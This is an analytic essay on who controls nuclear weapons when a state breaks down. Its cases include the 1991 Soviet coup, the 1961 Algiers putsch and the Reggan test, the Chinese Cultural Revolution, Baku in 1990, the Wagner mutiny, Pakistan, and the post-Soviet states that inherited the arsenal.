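In August 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, lost control of his country's nuclear weapons to his subordinates. He was on holiday at Foros in Crimea when a group of senior officials moved to stop him signing a new treaty between the Soviet republics. The plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov and the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. Sokov gives the fullest account of what happened to the nuclear forces.

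Communications at Gorbachev's villa went dead at 4.32 p.m. on 18 August, minutes before the plotters' delegation arrived. Kryuchkov later wrote that the aim was to stop Gorbachev from calling President George H. W. Bush or Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. The officers in charge of Gorbachev's console were supposed to obey only him, but they could reach him only through his bodyguards, who answered to the KGB and had orders to isolate him. General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the officers not to worry about the lost communications.

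The console stayed at Foros overnight. On the morning of 19 August Yazov learned that it was still there and ordered its return. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit responsible for the launch-control system, flew to Crimea and brought it back to Moscow after 7 p.m. Someone had reportedly erased its data, and it no longer worked. Gorbachev regained control only after he returned to Moscow on 21 August, about 73 hours after losing it.

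The plotters did not need Gorbachev's console to alert the nuclear forces. They raised the alert level on the morning of 19 August, when they announced that they had taken power, and lowered it around midday, though not to its normal level. Igor Kudrin, a submarine commander, later said that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines went on alert and that even those tied up at the pier were ready to fire.

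A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, described similar preparations. Staff from the 12th Main Directorate, the defence ministry department that guarded warheads, loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft for the first time he could remember. Crews received one envelope with arming codes and another with details of their target, and had to be ready to take off within an hour. An hour later, commanders relaxed the requirement to four hours.

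Sokov concludes that either Yazov or the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, must have used his own console to give the order. The alert could have served as a warning to the United States and NATO not to interfere, but it was dangerous partly because each side might have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

According to Hoffman, the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy all withheld their support from the coup, and the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly refused to follow the plotters' orders. Sokov doubts that this resistance would have been enough. Shaposhnikov could not prevent the alert at Khabarovsk, one of his own bases, because the order came from above him. Varennikov's ground forces also had short-range nuclear weapons, and the 12th Main Directorate apparently did not contest the order.

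Sokov thinks the plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup could have ordered retaliation if the early-warning system had registered a nuclear attack, but finds it unclear whether they could have launched without such a warning. Pauly and Sagan doubt that a launch required a warning, since that would have prevented even Gorbachev from using nuclear weapons first, and Hoffman reports that the Soviet leader had the authority to do so. Pauly and Sagan argue that if Hoffman is right, the plotters could plausibly have launched an unprovoked attack during the three days of the coup.

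They also suggest that officers who opposed the coup could have countermanded orders to particular units. Their example is Varennikov, but Sokov identifies him as a plotter, so they may have meant Shaposhnikov. The experience at Khabarovsk counts against the idea that officers could have countermanded orders this way. The general staff would also have been a weak check if its chief was cooperating with the plotters.

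Sokov attributes the alert to the loss of contact with Gorbachev. Once the system registered the president's console as out of contact, the other two consoles became fully functional, which let their holders raise the alert level. If Sokov is right, requiring a heightened alert before a launch gave little protection, because the plotters could order the alert themselves. The evidence for the alert seems fairly strong, since witnesses from two services describe it. Important details of Kazbek are still secret, so it remains uncertain what the plotters could have launched.

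Sokov emphasises that only three people were needed to take away the president's launch authority: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The government moved the leaders' bodyguards out of the KGB that September, and in December Yeltsin created a separate agency for government communications. Neither reform is known to have changed the launch system.

When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, Gorbachev's console passed to Yeltsin, whose authority over nuclear weapons nobody in Russia seriously questioned. The other two consoles went to Shaposhnikov and his chief of staff, who now led a joint military command that answered to the leaders of all the new states, so in practice none of them controlled it. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the leaders of the three other republics with nuclear weapons by special telephone, but they could not stop him from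 launching, and Ukraine sought a technical means of blocking a launch. By March 1992, officials who answered only to Yeltsin held all the consoles.

### Officers who act on their own judgement

No rule gave Shaposhnikov the power to decide who governed the Soviet Union. His refusal was an informal check that depended on his own view of who was legitimate. Two other cases show how hard it can be to tell such a check from a breach of civilian control.

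In 1969 China and the Soviet Union were close to war. That September the US secretary of state sent President Nixon a memorandum about a possible Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. In October Lin Biao, China's defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, ordered the armed forces onto higher alert. Feaver, summarising Stokes's research in Sokolski and Tertrais, describes the order as unauthorised. According to Stokes, Mao saw the order as an attempt to take control of nuclear weapons and use their political value to replace him. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China.

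A Soviet attack seemed possible, so Lin, as defence minister, had an obvious military reason to raise readiness, and Mao's suspicion is weak evidence of what he intended. The episode better illustrates how an alert can look like a bid for power when relations between a leader and his deputy have broken down. Informal checks did little here, since the order went out before Mao reacted.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried instead that a lawful president might misuse his authority. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, Milley called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president ordered a launch. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had done something similar in 1974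 when, worried by Nixon's behaviour, he told the military to check any nuclear order with him or Henry Kissinger.

Knight-Boyle points out that officers would have had no obligation to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have been unable to stop a launch even if someone had called them. Milley told Congress in September 2021 that he was not in the chain of command but in the chain of communication, as the president's main military adviser. This is a reasonable defence if he only wanted to make sure the president received advice, but it would not justify holding up a lawful order until he agreed with it.

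Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whose proposal Knight-Boyle discusses, object that military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and that relying on it is constitutionally harmful. The objection seems stronger when the presidency is in dispute. In January 2021 there was one president, and Milley worried about his behaviour. If two people had claimed the office, an instruction to call Milley first could have let him decide which of them commanded the nuclear forces. Yazov was also a senior military man acting on his own judgement, and he used his position to help the coup.

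Officers could more easily defend delaying a launch order than vetoing it, because a delay would not require them to claim a right to overrule the president. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected launch order should ask for more information and bring in other senior officials. Such a delay is possible only if there is time for questions, so it offers little protection when missiles appear to be on their way.

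### Proposals to change American launch authority

Most proposed reforms are designed for a president whose authority is undisputed but whom some people consider dangerous. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Knight-Boyle objects that the line between first use and retaliation may be unclear, and that restricting the commander-in-chief during a war may be unconstitutional. If the presidency were disputed, the bill would let a united Congress block a first strike by either claimant, but it would not stop a retaliatory order based on a false alarm.

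Betts and Waxman would require the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. A 2025 bill from Representative Scott Peters would have the defence secretary certify both points to Congress before a first strike. Of the legal reforms, certifying validity comes closest to solving the problem of two claimants, because an official would have to confirm that the order came from the real president. However, each claimant might appoint a different defence secretary.

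Knight-Boyle also warns that officials might lose time arguing about whether an attack was under way, and that the requirement would in practice give unelected people a veto. Proposals to require a second person's approval for every launch have similar problems. The second person would often be a presidential appointee, and if that person died or could not be reached, the United States might be unable to respond to an attack.

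William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would instead take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option of launching before an incoming attack has landed. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after maintenance, because their designers expected them to run continuously. He also fears that if the United States and Russia both took their missiles off high alert, they would race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

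These costs are serious. But in a breakdown, slower missiles, unlike legal reforms, would give officers more time to establish who was in charge, and the protection would depend less on the claimants obeying the law.

Knight-Boyle concludes that every alternative to sole authority proposed so far has unacceptable drawbacks, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk. Knight-Boyle also asks whether the present safeguards depend on a functioning democracy. The case for sole authority is weaker if people disagree about who has it, though the conclusion may be right for a stable government.

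### Central control or delegation

American presidents have sometimes delegated the decision to military commanders. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that allowed certain commanders to respond to other major attacks with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that these instructions would let a commander start a nuclear war on his own if he faced a large Soviet military move and could not reach the White House.

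Standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" were even more dangerous. From 1957 to 1968, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson changed them after all the advisers at an October 1968 meeting recommended it. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation of this kind appears to have ended in 1992, and the Pentagon finished installing coded controls on submarine missiles in 1997.

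Orders that let local commanders launch when they can't reach the leader would be particularly risky in a breakdown, because a leader can become unreachable for political reasons. Gorbachev was out of contact for three days without any foreign attack. If local commanders had held launch authority then, a false warning could have led one of them to fire.

Under central control, nobody can order a launch if the leader disappears and no one else has the codes. Governments usually give someone else a backup so that an enemy cannot disable the whole force by killing one person. But a backup also gives plotters a way to take control, and Sokov argues that the Soviet system gave them one in 1991. If launch authority is delegated to commanders, plotters would have to win over many more people to control the entire arsenal, but any one commander might use the weapons he holds.

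If no foreign attack is expected, paralysis seems much less dangerous than an unauthorised launch. A country can survive a few days without being able to launch, and nobody can recall a launched missile. The comparison is less clear if a rival might exploit the paralysis, which is why governments facing strong enemies have been reluctant to accept it.

In *Beyond the Rubicon*, a study of India, Pakistan and apartheid-era South Africa, Arceneaux (2019) attributes command arrangements to domestic instability, the presence of an enemy with stronger conventional forces, and the military's degree of independence. These pressures can conflict, as they do over dispersing weapons, where fear of invasion favours early delegation and fear of disloyal officers favours central control.

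Pakistan has recently centralised control further, but under the army. In November 2025 the Twenty-seventh Amendment to its constitution abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff committee and made the army chief also chief of defence forces. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The change brings the constitution closer to existing practice. In 2013, when the prime minister formally chaired the National Command Authority, Tertrais wrote that few people doubted the military would have the final say.

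The amendment may make conflicting orders from different services less likely, but it also makes the army chief's loyalty and survival more important. Feroz Khan, who wrote the Pakistani chapter in the same volume, regards the army chief as a stabilising influence through changes of government. Pauly and Sagan asked what would happen if the army chief held all authority and a radical replaced him, and Pakistan's 2025 reform makes their question more pressing.

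Governments are unlikely to prepare openly for a dispute over their own legitimacy. Gregory Giles, who drew lessons from the historical cases for Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks it is unrealistic to expect a state to plan how its nuclear weapons would be controlled after it collapses, partly because such planning can seem unpatriotic or even treasonous. He suggests that independent or semi-official organisations do this planning instead, using war games and alternative scenarios, so that they can help governments in a crisis.

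## Keeping hold of the weapons when an army divides

A few senior people settle a dispute over launch authority, but custody of the weapons depends on many more, including guards, technicians, drivers and local commanders. If an army divides, any of them may have to choose a side. In *What Happens When a Nuclear Weapons State Faces a Coup* (19FortyFive, 2023), Robert Farley surveyed past upheavals in nuclear-armed states and found none in which the weapons ended up on different sides of a civil conflict. Some came uncomfortably close to a loss of control, however.

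### What a faction gains from a warhead

A faction that seized a warhead might lack the codes, parts or trained people needed to detonate it. Jenkins (2013), in *When Armies Divide*, thinks that a weapon with little military use could still have great psychological value. Peter Feaver, who reviewed the historical cases in Sokolski and Tertrais, finds that in each case control of the weapons was a sign of who really held power. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his security chief illegally took his launch console and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

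A warhead also gives its holders something to bargain with. The government can't be sure that the holders will never find a technician who can make it work, and foreign states that would ignore a provincial mutiny would have to talk to mutineers with a nuclear weapon. In 1978 the political scientist Lewis Dunn predicted that access to nuclear weapons could become a source of power and leverage in coup-prone countries. Even a locked warhead contains valuable nuclear material. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, points out that all known nuclear thefts have been of such material rather than finished weapons, and that none took place amid political turmoil.

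Feaver suggests that governments put the symbolism of nuclear weapons to good use by announcing that anyone who wants to be recognised as a country's ruler must first show that its weapons are safe and secure. He admits that this policy might have obliged the United States to recognise the Soviet coup leaders of August 1991. It would also give anyone seeking power another reason to seize the weapons.

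### How to judge a near miss

It is hard to know what to learn from a near miss. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Pauly and Sagan, who cite this example in Sokolski and Tertrais, propose three questions for deciding which interpretation is better.

One question about a near miss is how close it came to disaster, meaning how likely it was that someone would have stolen or used a weapon if conditions had been slightly different. If a power plant has five safety devices, for example, an incident in which four fail is closer to an accident than one in which two fail. Another question is what prevented the disaster. The incident is somewhat reassuring if a safeguard worked as designed, but not if people improvised or were lucky. A third is what the organisation learned, because a system that has not been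 reformed is just as likely to fail next time.

Bunn notes that in most of the historical cases, nobody knows in detail who was trying to get the weapons, what they planned to do with them, or how close they came.

### Algeria, April 1961

By April 1961 France had about 480,000 troops in Algeria, and President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, officers led by Generals Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller seized Algiers to stop him. Scientists and soldiers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara. They had planned it for 24 April or soon after, but put it off until 1 May because the device was not ready.

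Bruno Tertrais has used memoirs, interviews and information from the French Atomic Energy Commission to reconstruct what followed. De Gaulle learned of the coup early on 22 April and brought the test forward within hours. Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, a fellow air force officer who was in charge of the tests, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" because "it will always be useful", but Thiry gave a vague answer.

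His position was difficult because the base answered to Paris for the tests but to the Sahara command for local defence. General Gustave Mentré, who led the Sahara command, sided with the rebels, and his headquarters told every unit in the region to obey Challe. Some of the armoured troops at Reggan also sympathised with the revolt. The base commander kept them out in the desert sun for hours on the pretext of an exercise.

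The civilian scientists urged Thiry to go ahead with the test because the rising heat threatened their instruments and they feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris. A heavily guarded convoy set off for the test tower empty, while an engineer drove the core of the device there in his Citroën 2CV. The device exploded at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but the people at Reggan did not know this.

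Historians have disagreed about why France hurried. Donald Brennan in 1968 and Leonard Spector in 1987 described the test as a way to keep the bomb from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, spoke to former French officials and in 2008 classed the story as "never happened". Tertrais rejects both versions, arguing that de Gaulle brought the test forward because of the coup, but mainly to show the army and the world that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle said much the same in interviews in the 1990s. Tertrais adds that if de Gaulle had mainly feared a seizure, he would have ordered the staff to destroy the device immediately.

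The fear of seizure seems to have mattered more at Reggan. Sandstorms would normally have led Thiry to postpone the test, but he went ahead. The designers had expected a yield of 6 to 18 kilotons, but a classified French report puts it at 0.7 to 1.2.

Jenkins's later account is closer to Tertrais's. He accepts that Challe asked for the device and that Paris pushed for the test, and emphasises that the rebels never tried to seize the device. RAND's announcement of his book, *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (Orr, 2013), left de Gaulle's motive an open question. Tertrais's explanation is the best supported, though it relies heavily on people's memories of events decades earlier.

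The rebels were not very close to having a usable bomb. They sent no troops to Reggan, and Salan and Jouhaud had openly opposed the nuclear programme. The device was also an experiment, not a weapon, and needed equipment in the test tower. But Pauly and Sagan think the episode was dangerous, because the outcome depended on Thiry, who seriously considered Challe's request. They also ask whether the French had put the equipment in the tower for security or merely for convenience, in which case it gave protection only by luck.

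France's response was mostly political. According to Tertrais, de Gaulle introduced direct presidential elections in 1962 partly because he thought a president needed more legitimacy to have sole authority over nuclear weapons. France continued testing in Algeria until 1966, four years after Algerian independence, so it did not conclude that nuclear devices should stay out of unstable territory.

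### China, 1966 and 1967

China's leader, Mao Zedong, started the Cultural Revolution himself, whereas the rebels in Algeria opposed the head of state. Mark Stokes describes how the upheaval reached the weapons programme in September 1966, when engineers at Factory 221, a weapons plant in the western province of Qinghai, split into rival factions.

The next month the new missile force fired a medium-range missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across China. It flew over populated areas and exploded as planned in western Xinjiang. Stokes writes that some saw this as an unauthorised test, inspired by radical calls to speed up the programme. But Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, later called it "a somewhat risky assignment" and said the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". He probably would not have called it an assignment if the missile force had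 acted alone. The test is better evidence that political pressure can make a government take reckless risks than that a faction can take control of a weapon.

The danger to custody was greater in early 1967. In January, radicals from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted. In February, the military commander of Xinjiang, Wang Enmao, threatened to seize the test base at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young militants carrying out the Cultural Revolution. On 23 February, troops in Qinghai's capital stormed a newspaper building occupied by radicals, including some from Factory 221, and killed 169 civilians.

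On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and sent the army to take control of the factory. Order returned quickly enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June.

There is no public evidence that any faction obtained a warhead, but the record is too thin to establish how close any came. The efforts that protected the weapons were largely improvised and depended on Nie and Zhou keeping enough authority for troops to obey them. One safeguard was already in place, as 22 Base had kept the warheads separate from the missile troops since 1964.

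By 1969, officers had begun moving the central stockpile to Taibai County, in the mountains of Shaanxi province. The unrest may have prompted the move, but Stokes gives two other possible reasons. A 1958 survey had already identified Taibai as a candidate site, and the county was further from the Soviet border at a time when China feared a Soviet attack. A drawback of the new arrangement is that warheads have to travel by road and rail between Taibai and smaller stores at the missile bases, and they are most vulnerable to theft or accident on the way.

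### Baku, January 1990

As Soviet authority weakened in Azerbaijan, nationalists there reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons. The danger came from a hostile population around isolated bases, even though the army did not split.

Nikolai Sokov bases his account of the main incident on an anonymous interview with a participant in the summer of 1991. A source from another government agency confirmed the outline that autumn. At least three Tu-22M3 bombers had landed at an airfield near Baku to take nuclear weapons back to Russia. A crowd, mostly women, children and old men, got onto the runway to stop them leaving, and word reached the base that armed men were coming in trucks or buses. The captain in charge had his gunner fire the bomber's cannon into the concrete, starting near the aircraft and moving steadily towards the crowd. The people ran, and the bombers took off.

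Two other reports are weaker. The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote that attackers captured the commander of an air defence unit with nuclear weapons, but his men held out because they had earlier been ordered to dig trenches. Andrew and Leslie Cockburn reported a 24-hour battle at a naval base with nuclear torpedoes. Sokov is not sure whether there were any such torpedoes in Azerbaijan or whether the two reports describe the same fight.

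Of the cases here, the evacuation from Baku probably came closest to the physical loss of a weapon. Moving the weapons to safety meant taking them out of their bunkers and onto a runway occupied by a crowd. Pauly and Sagan point out that nobody has established whether these weapons had coded locks. The captain improvised a solution that might have failed if the armed men had arrived earlier or the crowd had not moved.

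The Soviet government learned more from Baku than France had from Algeria. Over the following year it removed its short-range nuclear weapons from almost all the smaller republics, in near-total secrecy. Sokov believes that by the spring of 1991 they remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Because the move was rushed, record-keeping was often poor, and some storage sites received more warheads than they could safely hold. It took about 15 years to relieve the overcrowding.

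### The Wagner mutiny, June 2023

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, began a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. His men occupied an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the mutiny the next day after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, wrote in the Taipei Times that November that some of Prigozhin's men had "allegedly approached" Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage site south of Moscow. The claim is unconfirmed. Even if it is true, being near a storage site is very different from getting inside it, and doesn't show what the men intended.

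Ramberg thinks the chance of an unauthorised group capturing and detonating an intact weapon is extremely low but not zero. Attackers would first have to get past the guards. Most Russian tactical weapons, apart from gravity bombs, are unassembled and have digital locks, and mounting one on a missile would require help from the defence ministry department that looks after them. He is more worried that a leader facing defeat or overthrow might use the weapons himself.

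A political bargain ended the mutiny before the guards at nuclear sites had to decide whether to resist Russian soldiers they might have fought beside in Ukraine. Russia has not said publicly what it learned about protecting its storage sites. Ramberg complains that Washington had not thought much about the problem. Neither the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy nor the US intelligence agencies' February 2023 threat assessment mentioned that turmoil inside Russia could endanger its arsenal.

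### Pakistan's changes of government

Pakistan has had several abrupt changes of leadership since it began its weapons programme, and Feroz Khan argues that none of them put the weapons at risk. He served in the organisations that managed the programme, so he knows the system well but has some stake in its reputation.

The most sudden change came on 17 August 1988, when a plane crash killed General Zia-ul-Haq, who was both president and army chief, along with much of the military leadership. By then Pakistan had enough material to assemble a few devices at short notice. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who took over the army, could have declared martial law but let the Senate chairman, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, become acting president, as the constitution required. Ishaq Khan had helped oversee the nuclear programme since the 1970s and now took charge of it.

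In July 1993 the army made both Ishaq Khan and the prime minister resign. Ishaq Khan did not trust the interim government, so he handed the secret nuclear files to the army chief. General Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999 put the presidency and the army under one man again. The Strategic Plans Division, which the army had set up in 1998 to manage the arsenal, stayed in place when civilians returned to power in 2008. By 2013 it had about 20,000 security troops of its own.

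Feroz Khan attributes this continuity to a national consensus. Pakistan's politicians, generals and scientists fought over who should govern, but they all wanted the weapons programme to survive, and each new leader continued it. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that custody is safer when rival factions are not fighting over the weapons.

These cases are less reassuring about what would happen if the army divided, because it stayed united in all of them. Giles also thinks the arrangements of 1988 and 1993 look more like a default than a plan. Both relied on Ishaq Khan being available and acting sensibly. Whatever protected the warheads did not stop the scientist A. Q. Khan from selling nuclear technology abroad.

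The other doubt is whether insiders can be trusted. In 1995 the army arrested 40 officers over a coup plot led by a general with alleged links to Islamic fundamentalists. Two attempts to assassinate Musharraf in 2003 involved members of the security forces, and in January 2011 one of the governor of Punjab's bodyguards murdered him. Bunn adds that militants apparently had inside help when they attacked the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi and the Mehran naval base. None of these people is known to have guarded nuclear weapons, but they had all passed some kind of screening.

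Early screening in the nuclear programme could also be badly misdirected. Zia suspected scientists of secretly belonging to the Ahmadi religious minority, and managers sidelined many of them without proof. Feroz Khan himself calls this bigoted. Pakistan later created a formal programme to vet personnel, but Pauly and Sagan found no good evidence on how well it works.

They also describe how the insider threat could combine with a foreign crisis. If a militant group with support from Pakistani intelligence attacked India, Pakistan might move its weapons out of their bases in case India struck back. An insider would then find it easier to help steal one.

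### Optimists and pessimists

Feaver uses the cases to revisit an old debate about the spread of nuclear weapons. Optimists, such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, think governments understand how unusual these weapons are and build careful procedures for them. They expect control systems to weaken under stress but not fail, and apparent near misses to look less alarming on closer study. Pessimists, such as Sagan, think technical safeguards are only as reliable as the procedures around them and the people who follow those procedures. They expect states to learn by trial and error, and they expect accidents when people improvise hurriedly with complex systems.

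The table compares these predictions with the cases. It draws on Feaver's judgements except in the last row, which applies his scheme to an event that happened ten years after he wrote.

| Case | Supports the optimists | Supports the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1961 | De Gaulle kept command, and the officers at the site finally obeyed him. | Commands overlapped, and the staff improvised the device's transport. |
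| China, 1966–67 | No known loss or accident. China later put security ahead of readiness. | Factions split the weapons plants, and the missile force flew a live warhead over populated areas. |
| Baku, 1990 | Soldiers stayed loyal and got the weapons out. | The rushed withdrawals led to poor records and crowded stores. |
| Pakistan, 1977–2013 | Control of the programme passed on in an orderly way after each upheaval. | The A. Q. Khan network flourished, and outsiders know little about daily custody. |
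| Wagner, 2023 | No known breach of a nuclear site. | A political deal ended the mutiny before it could test the guards. |

Feaver thinks the French and Soviet cases support the pessimists more than the optimists, and that the Chinese case is nearly balanced. He is less sure about Pakistan because too little information is public. Both he and Sagan argued the pessimists' side long before these studies appeared, which may influence how they interpret the studies.

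Still, the pessimists seem to have the better explanation of what happened. In Algeria, China and Baku, the result depended on particular people making decisions under pressure, usually without a plan. The optimists' best evidence is that nobody lost a weapon, but there are too few cases for this to prove much. Even if the chance of losing a weapon had been 50 per cent in each of the four crises, leaving Pakistan aside, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of losing none. Sagan compares this kind of success to landing safely after a wing cracks and the engines fail, which leaves a passenger glad to be alive but doesn't show that the aircraft is sound.

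### Precautions that follow from the cases

The clearest precaution is to move weapons out of unstable regions early. Sokov considers this the only reliable way to keep them safe, because once order breaks down, their safety depends on whoever happens to be guarding them. Waiting can also make removal politically impossible. By November 1991, Soviet foreign ministry experts doubted they could still withdraw the weapons from the other republics.

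Several of the ten lessons Giles draws from the case studies concern ordinary administration. He recommends that leaders write rules in advance that restrict the movement of nuclear material, and that they give nuclear sites explicit instructions under those rules as soon as a domestic crisis begins. No public record shows that the French government told staff at Reggan how to keep the device from the rebels, or what to do if the rebels got hold of it. The staff carried out the normal test procedure faster.

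Giles also wants much stricter accounting, which he thinks governments neglect because it is dull. A state that does not know exactly how many weapons it has, and where they are, cannot tell whether one is missing. Stable countries can lose track of weapons too. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two air bases because crews had failed to remove the warheads.

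Another lesson is to distrust official reassurances, because central governments tend to exaggerate their control over their weapons in a crisis, to save face or to discourage foreign interference. Giles wants other governments and journalists to challenge such claims, although he concedes that this could have unintended consequences. For example, a public challenge might reveal to a faction that the guards at a particular site are wavering.

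Giles also questions whether the regular army is always the best guardian. Alternatives include civilian scientists, international safekeeping, or a special unit outside the normal chain of command, like China's 22 Base. A separate unit makes it harder for rebellious missile troops to arm themselves, but it also concentrates the risk in one commander, whom every faction will want to win over.

Paying the guards is a more modest measure. Feaver notes that falling Soviet defence spending damaged military professionalism, and that soldiers had divided loyalties when one government paid them and another gave them orders. A government in trouble could reduce this problem fairly cheaply by paying its nuclear units before others.

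### Why a large arsenal is different

The historical cases involved a single test device, a young stockpile or weapons at the edge of a large country. A split in the American armed forces would affect thousands of warheads at once, and no past case is comparable. What follows is therefore inferred from how the arsenal is arranged.

Removing the weapons early would be much harder in the United States. Several bombers were enough to carry the weapons out of Baku, but the Soviet government needed about a year to bring back its short-range weapons from the smaller republics, even with a united army. The American missile fields extend across five states, and the submarines use one port in Washington state and another in Georgia. In a conflict along regional lines, both sides might have nuclear forces on their territory from the start.

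More sites also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If there were 20 sites, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of its guards changing sides, the chance of this happening at one or more sites would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. But loyalties within an army are not independent, because units watch each other and often follow the same senior officers. Losing custody at many sites might therefore be more likely than this calculation implies, and losing it at just one site less likely.

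The risks also differ by type of weapon. Missiles in silos are very hard to steal, so the main question is whose orders their crews would follow. Bombs and stored warheads are easier to move, which makes the loyalty of guards and transport units more important. Crowds and rebel troops can't reach submarines at sea, but a captain whose loyalty was in doubt would also be difficult to replace. The crew would learn about events at home mainly from the navy's messages, which might contradict each other.

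China's centralised storage leaves fewer places to defend, but a faction that won over the guards at the main complex might gain a large share of the country's warheads at once.

In Algeria, the rebels could at most have seized a test device unusable as a weapon. A faction in a divided superpower might obtain complete weapons, the missiles or aircraft to deliver them and crews trained to operate them. If both sides also had the codes, the country could have two nuclear-armed governments fighting over the same territory, each afraid that the other would strike first.

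## Successor states, stolen material and scientists for hire

If two nuclear-armed governments in one country become separate states, the number of nuclear powers rises without anyone building a new bomb. A breakdown can also spread nuclear capability when insiders steal uranium or plutonium, or when weapons scientists go to work for foreign governments. Most of the evidence comes from the end of the Soviet Union, which left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new states.

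### What Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited

Russia had more than two-thirds of these weapons. Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) gives these figures for the other three states. A dash means that there were none or that no figure is available.

| State | Long-range missiles | Warheads on them | Bombers | Cruise missiles for the bombers | Short-range weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
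| Ukraine | 176 | 1,240 | 44 | about 600 | about 2,600 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 1,040 | 40 | 370 | – |
| Belarus | 81 | 81 | – | – | more than 100 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Estimates of Ukraine's cruise missiles range from 588 to more than 1,000, and Polskie Radio puts its short-range weapons at up to 4,000. Even by the lower estimates, Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world and Kazakhstan the fourth. Ukraine's long-range warheads alone numbered about three times China's total today.

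None of the three successor states could fire the weapons, because launch authority had stayed in Moscow and the missile force's command cables led there. Ukraine also could not add the "blocking button" it wanted without Russia's agreement, as the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told the government in April 1992.

Custody of the warheads was less settled. According to Nikolai Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, officers in all the strategic units in Ukraine had sworn allegiance to Ukraine by the end of April 1992. The guards at two warhead stores did the same in May, and the remaining guards did so in 1993. Ukraine then had physical possession of the warheads but not the codes to arm them. Before the guards changed sides, the Russian defence ministry department that looked after the warheads had removed the targeting data from the cruise missiles.

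In the autumn of 1991, Ukraine's new military staff studied whether the country could use the nuclear weapons on its territory to deter Russia. The long-range missiles were aimed at American targets and could not hit anything nearer than the Urals, so Moscow was too close to target. Retargeting them would have meant taking over the whole control system. Russian missile experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months, but the Ukrainian staff advised against trying, because Ukraine would also have had to learn to make and maintain warheads. Gregory Giles, in the same volume, suspects that divided loyalties among the technical experts biased the study towards that conclusion.

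Sokov concludes from this history that new states will try to acquire as many nuclear weapons as they can, whatever they promised before independence. Budjeryn, who worked from archives in the successor states, finds that none of the three seriously considered keeping a permanent deterrent. In her account, Ukraine claimed ownership of the weapons so that it could demand compensation and equal standing with Russia. The 1991 study shows that Ukraine did explore keeping a deterrent, but its later conduct fits Budjeryn's account better. Ukraine never tried to build the infrastructure a deterrent would have needed, and most of the politicians who wanted to keep some missiles described this as temporary.

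### The halt of February 1992

In December 1991 the three republics agreed to send all their short-range weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992. On 23 February 1992 the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered a stop to the transfers, and he announced it on 12 March. He said Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. Officials in Moscow suspected him of testing whether Ukraine could keep them. American officials thought, correctly in Budjeryn's view, that he wanted leverage with Russia and security guarantees from the West.

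Russia and Ukraine were then competing for the loyalty of the former Soviet forces. On 13 February, crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never brought them back. The general commanding a heavy bomber division at Uzin later said he was ordered that month to move all its bombers to Russia and refused. A retired Ukrainian intelligence chief told RFE/RL that civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a major storage base, called the removal of warheads a mistake.

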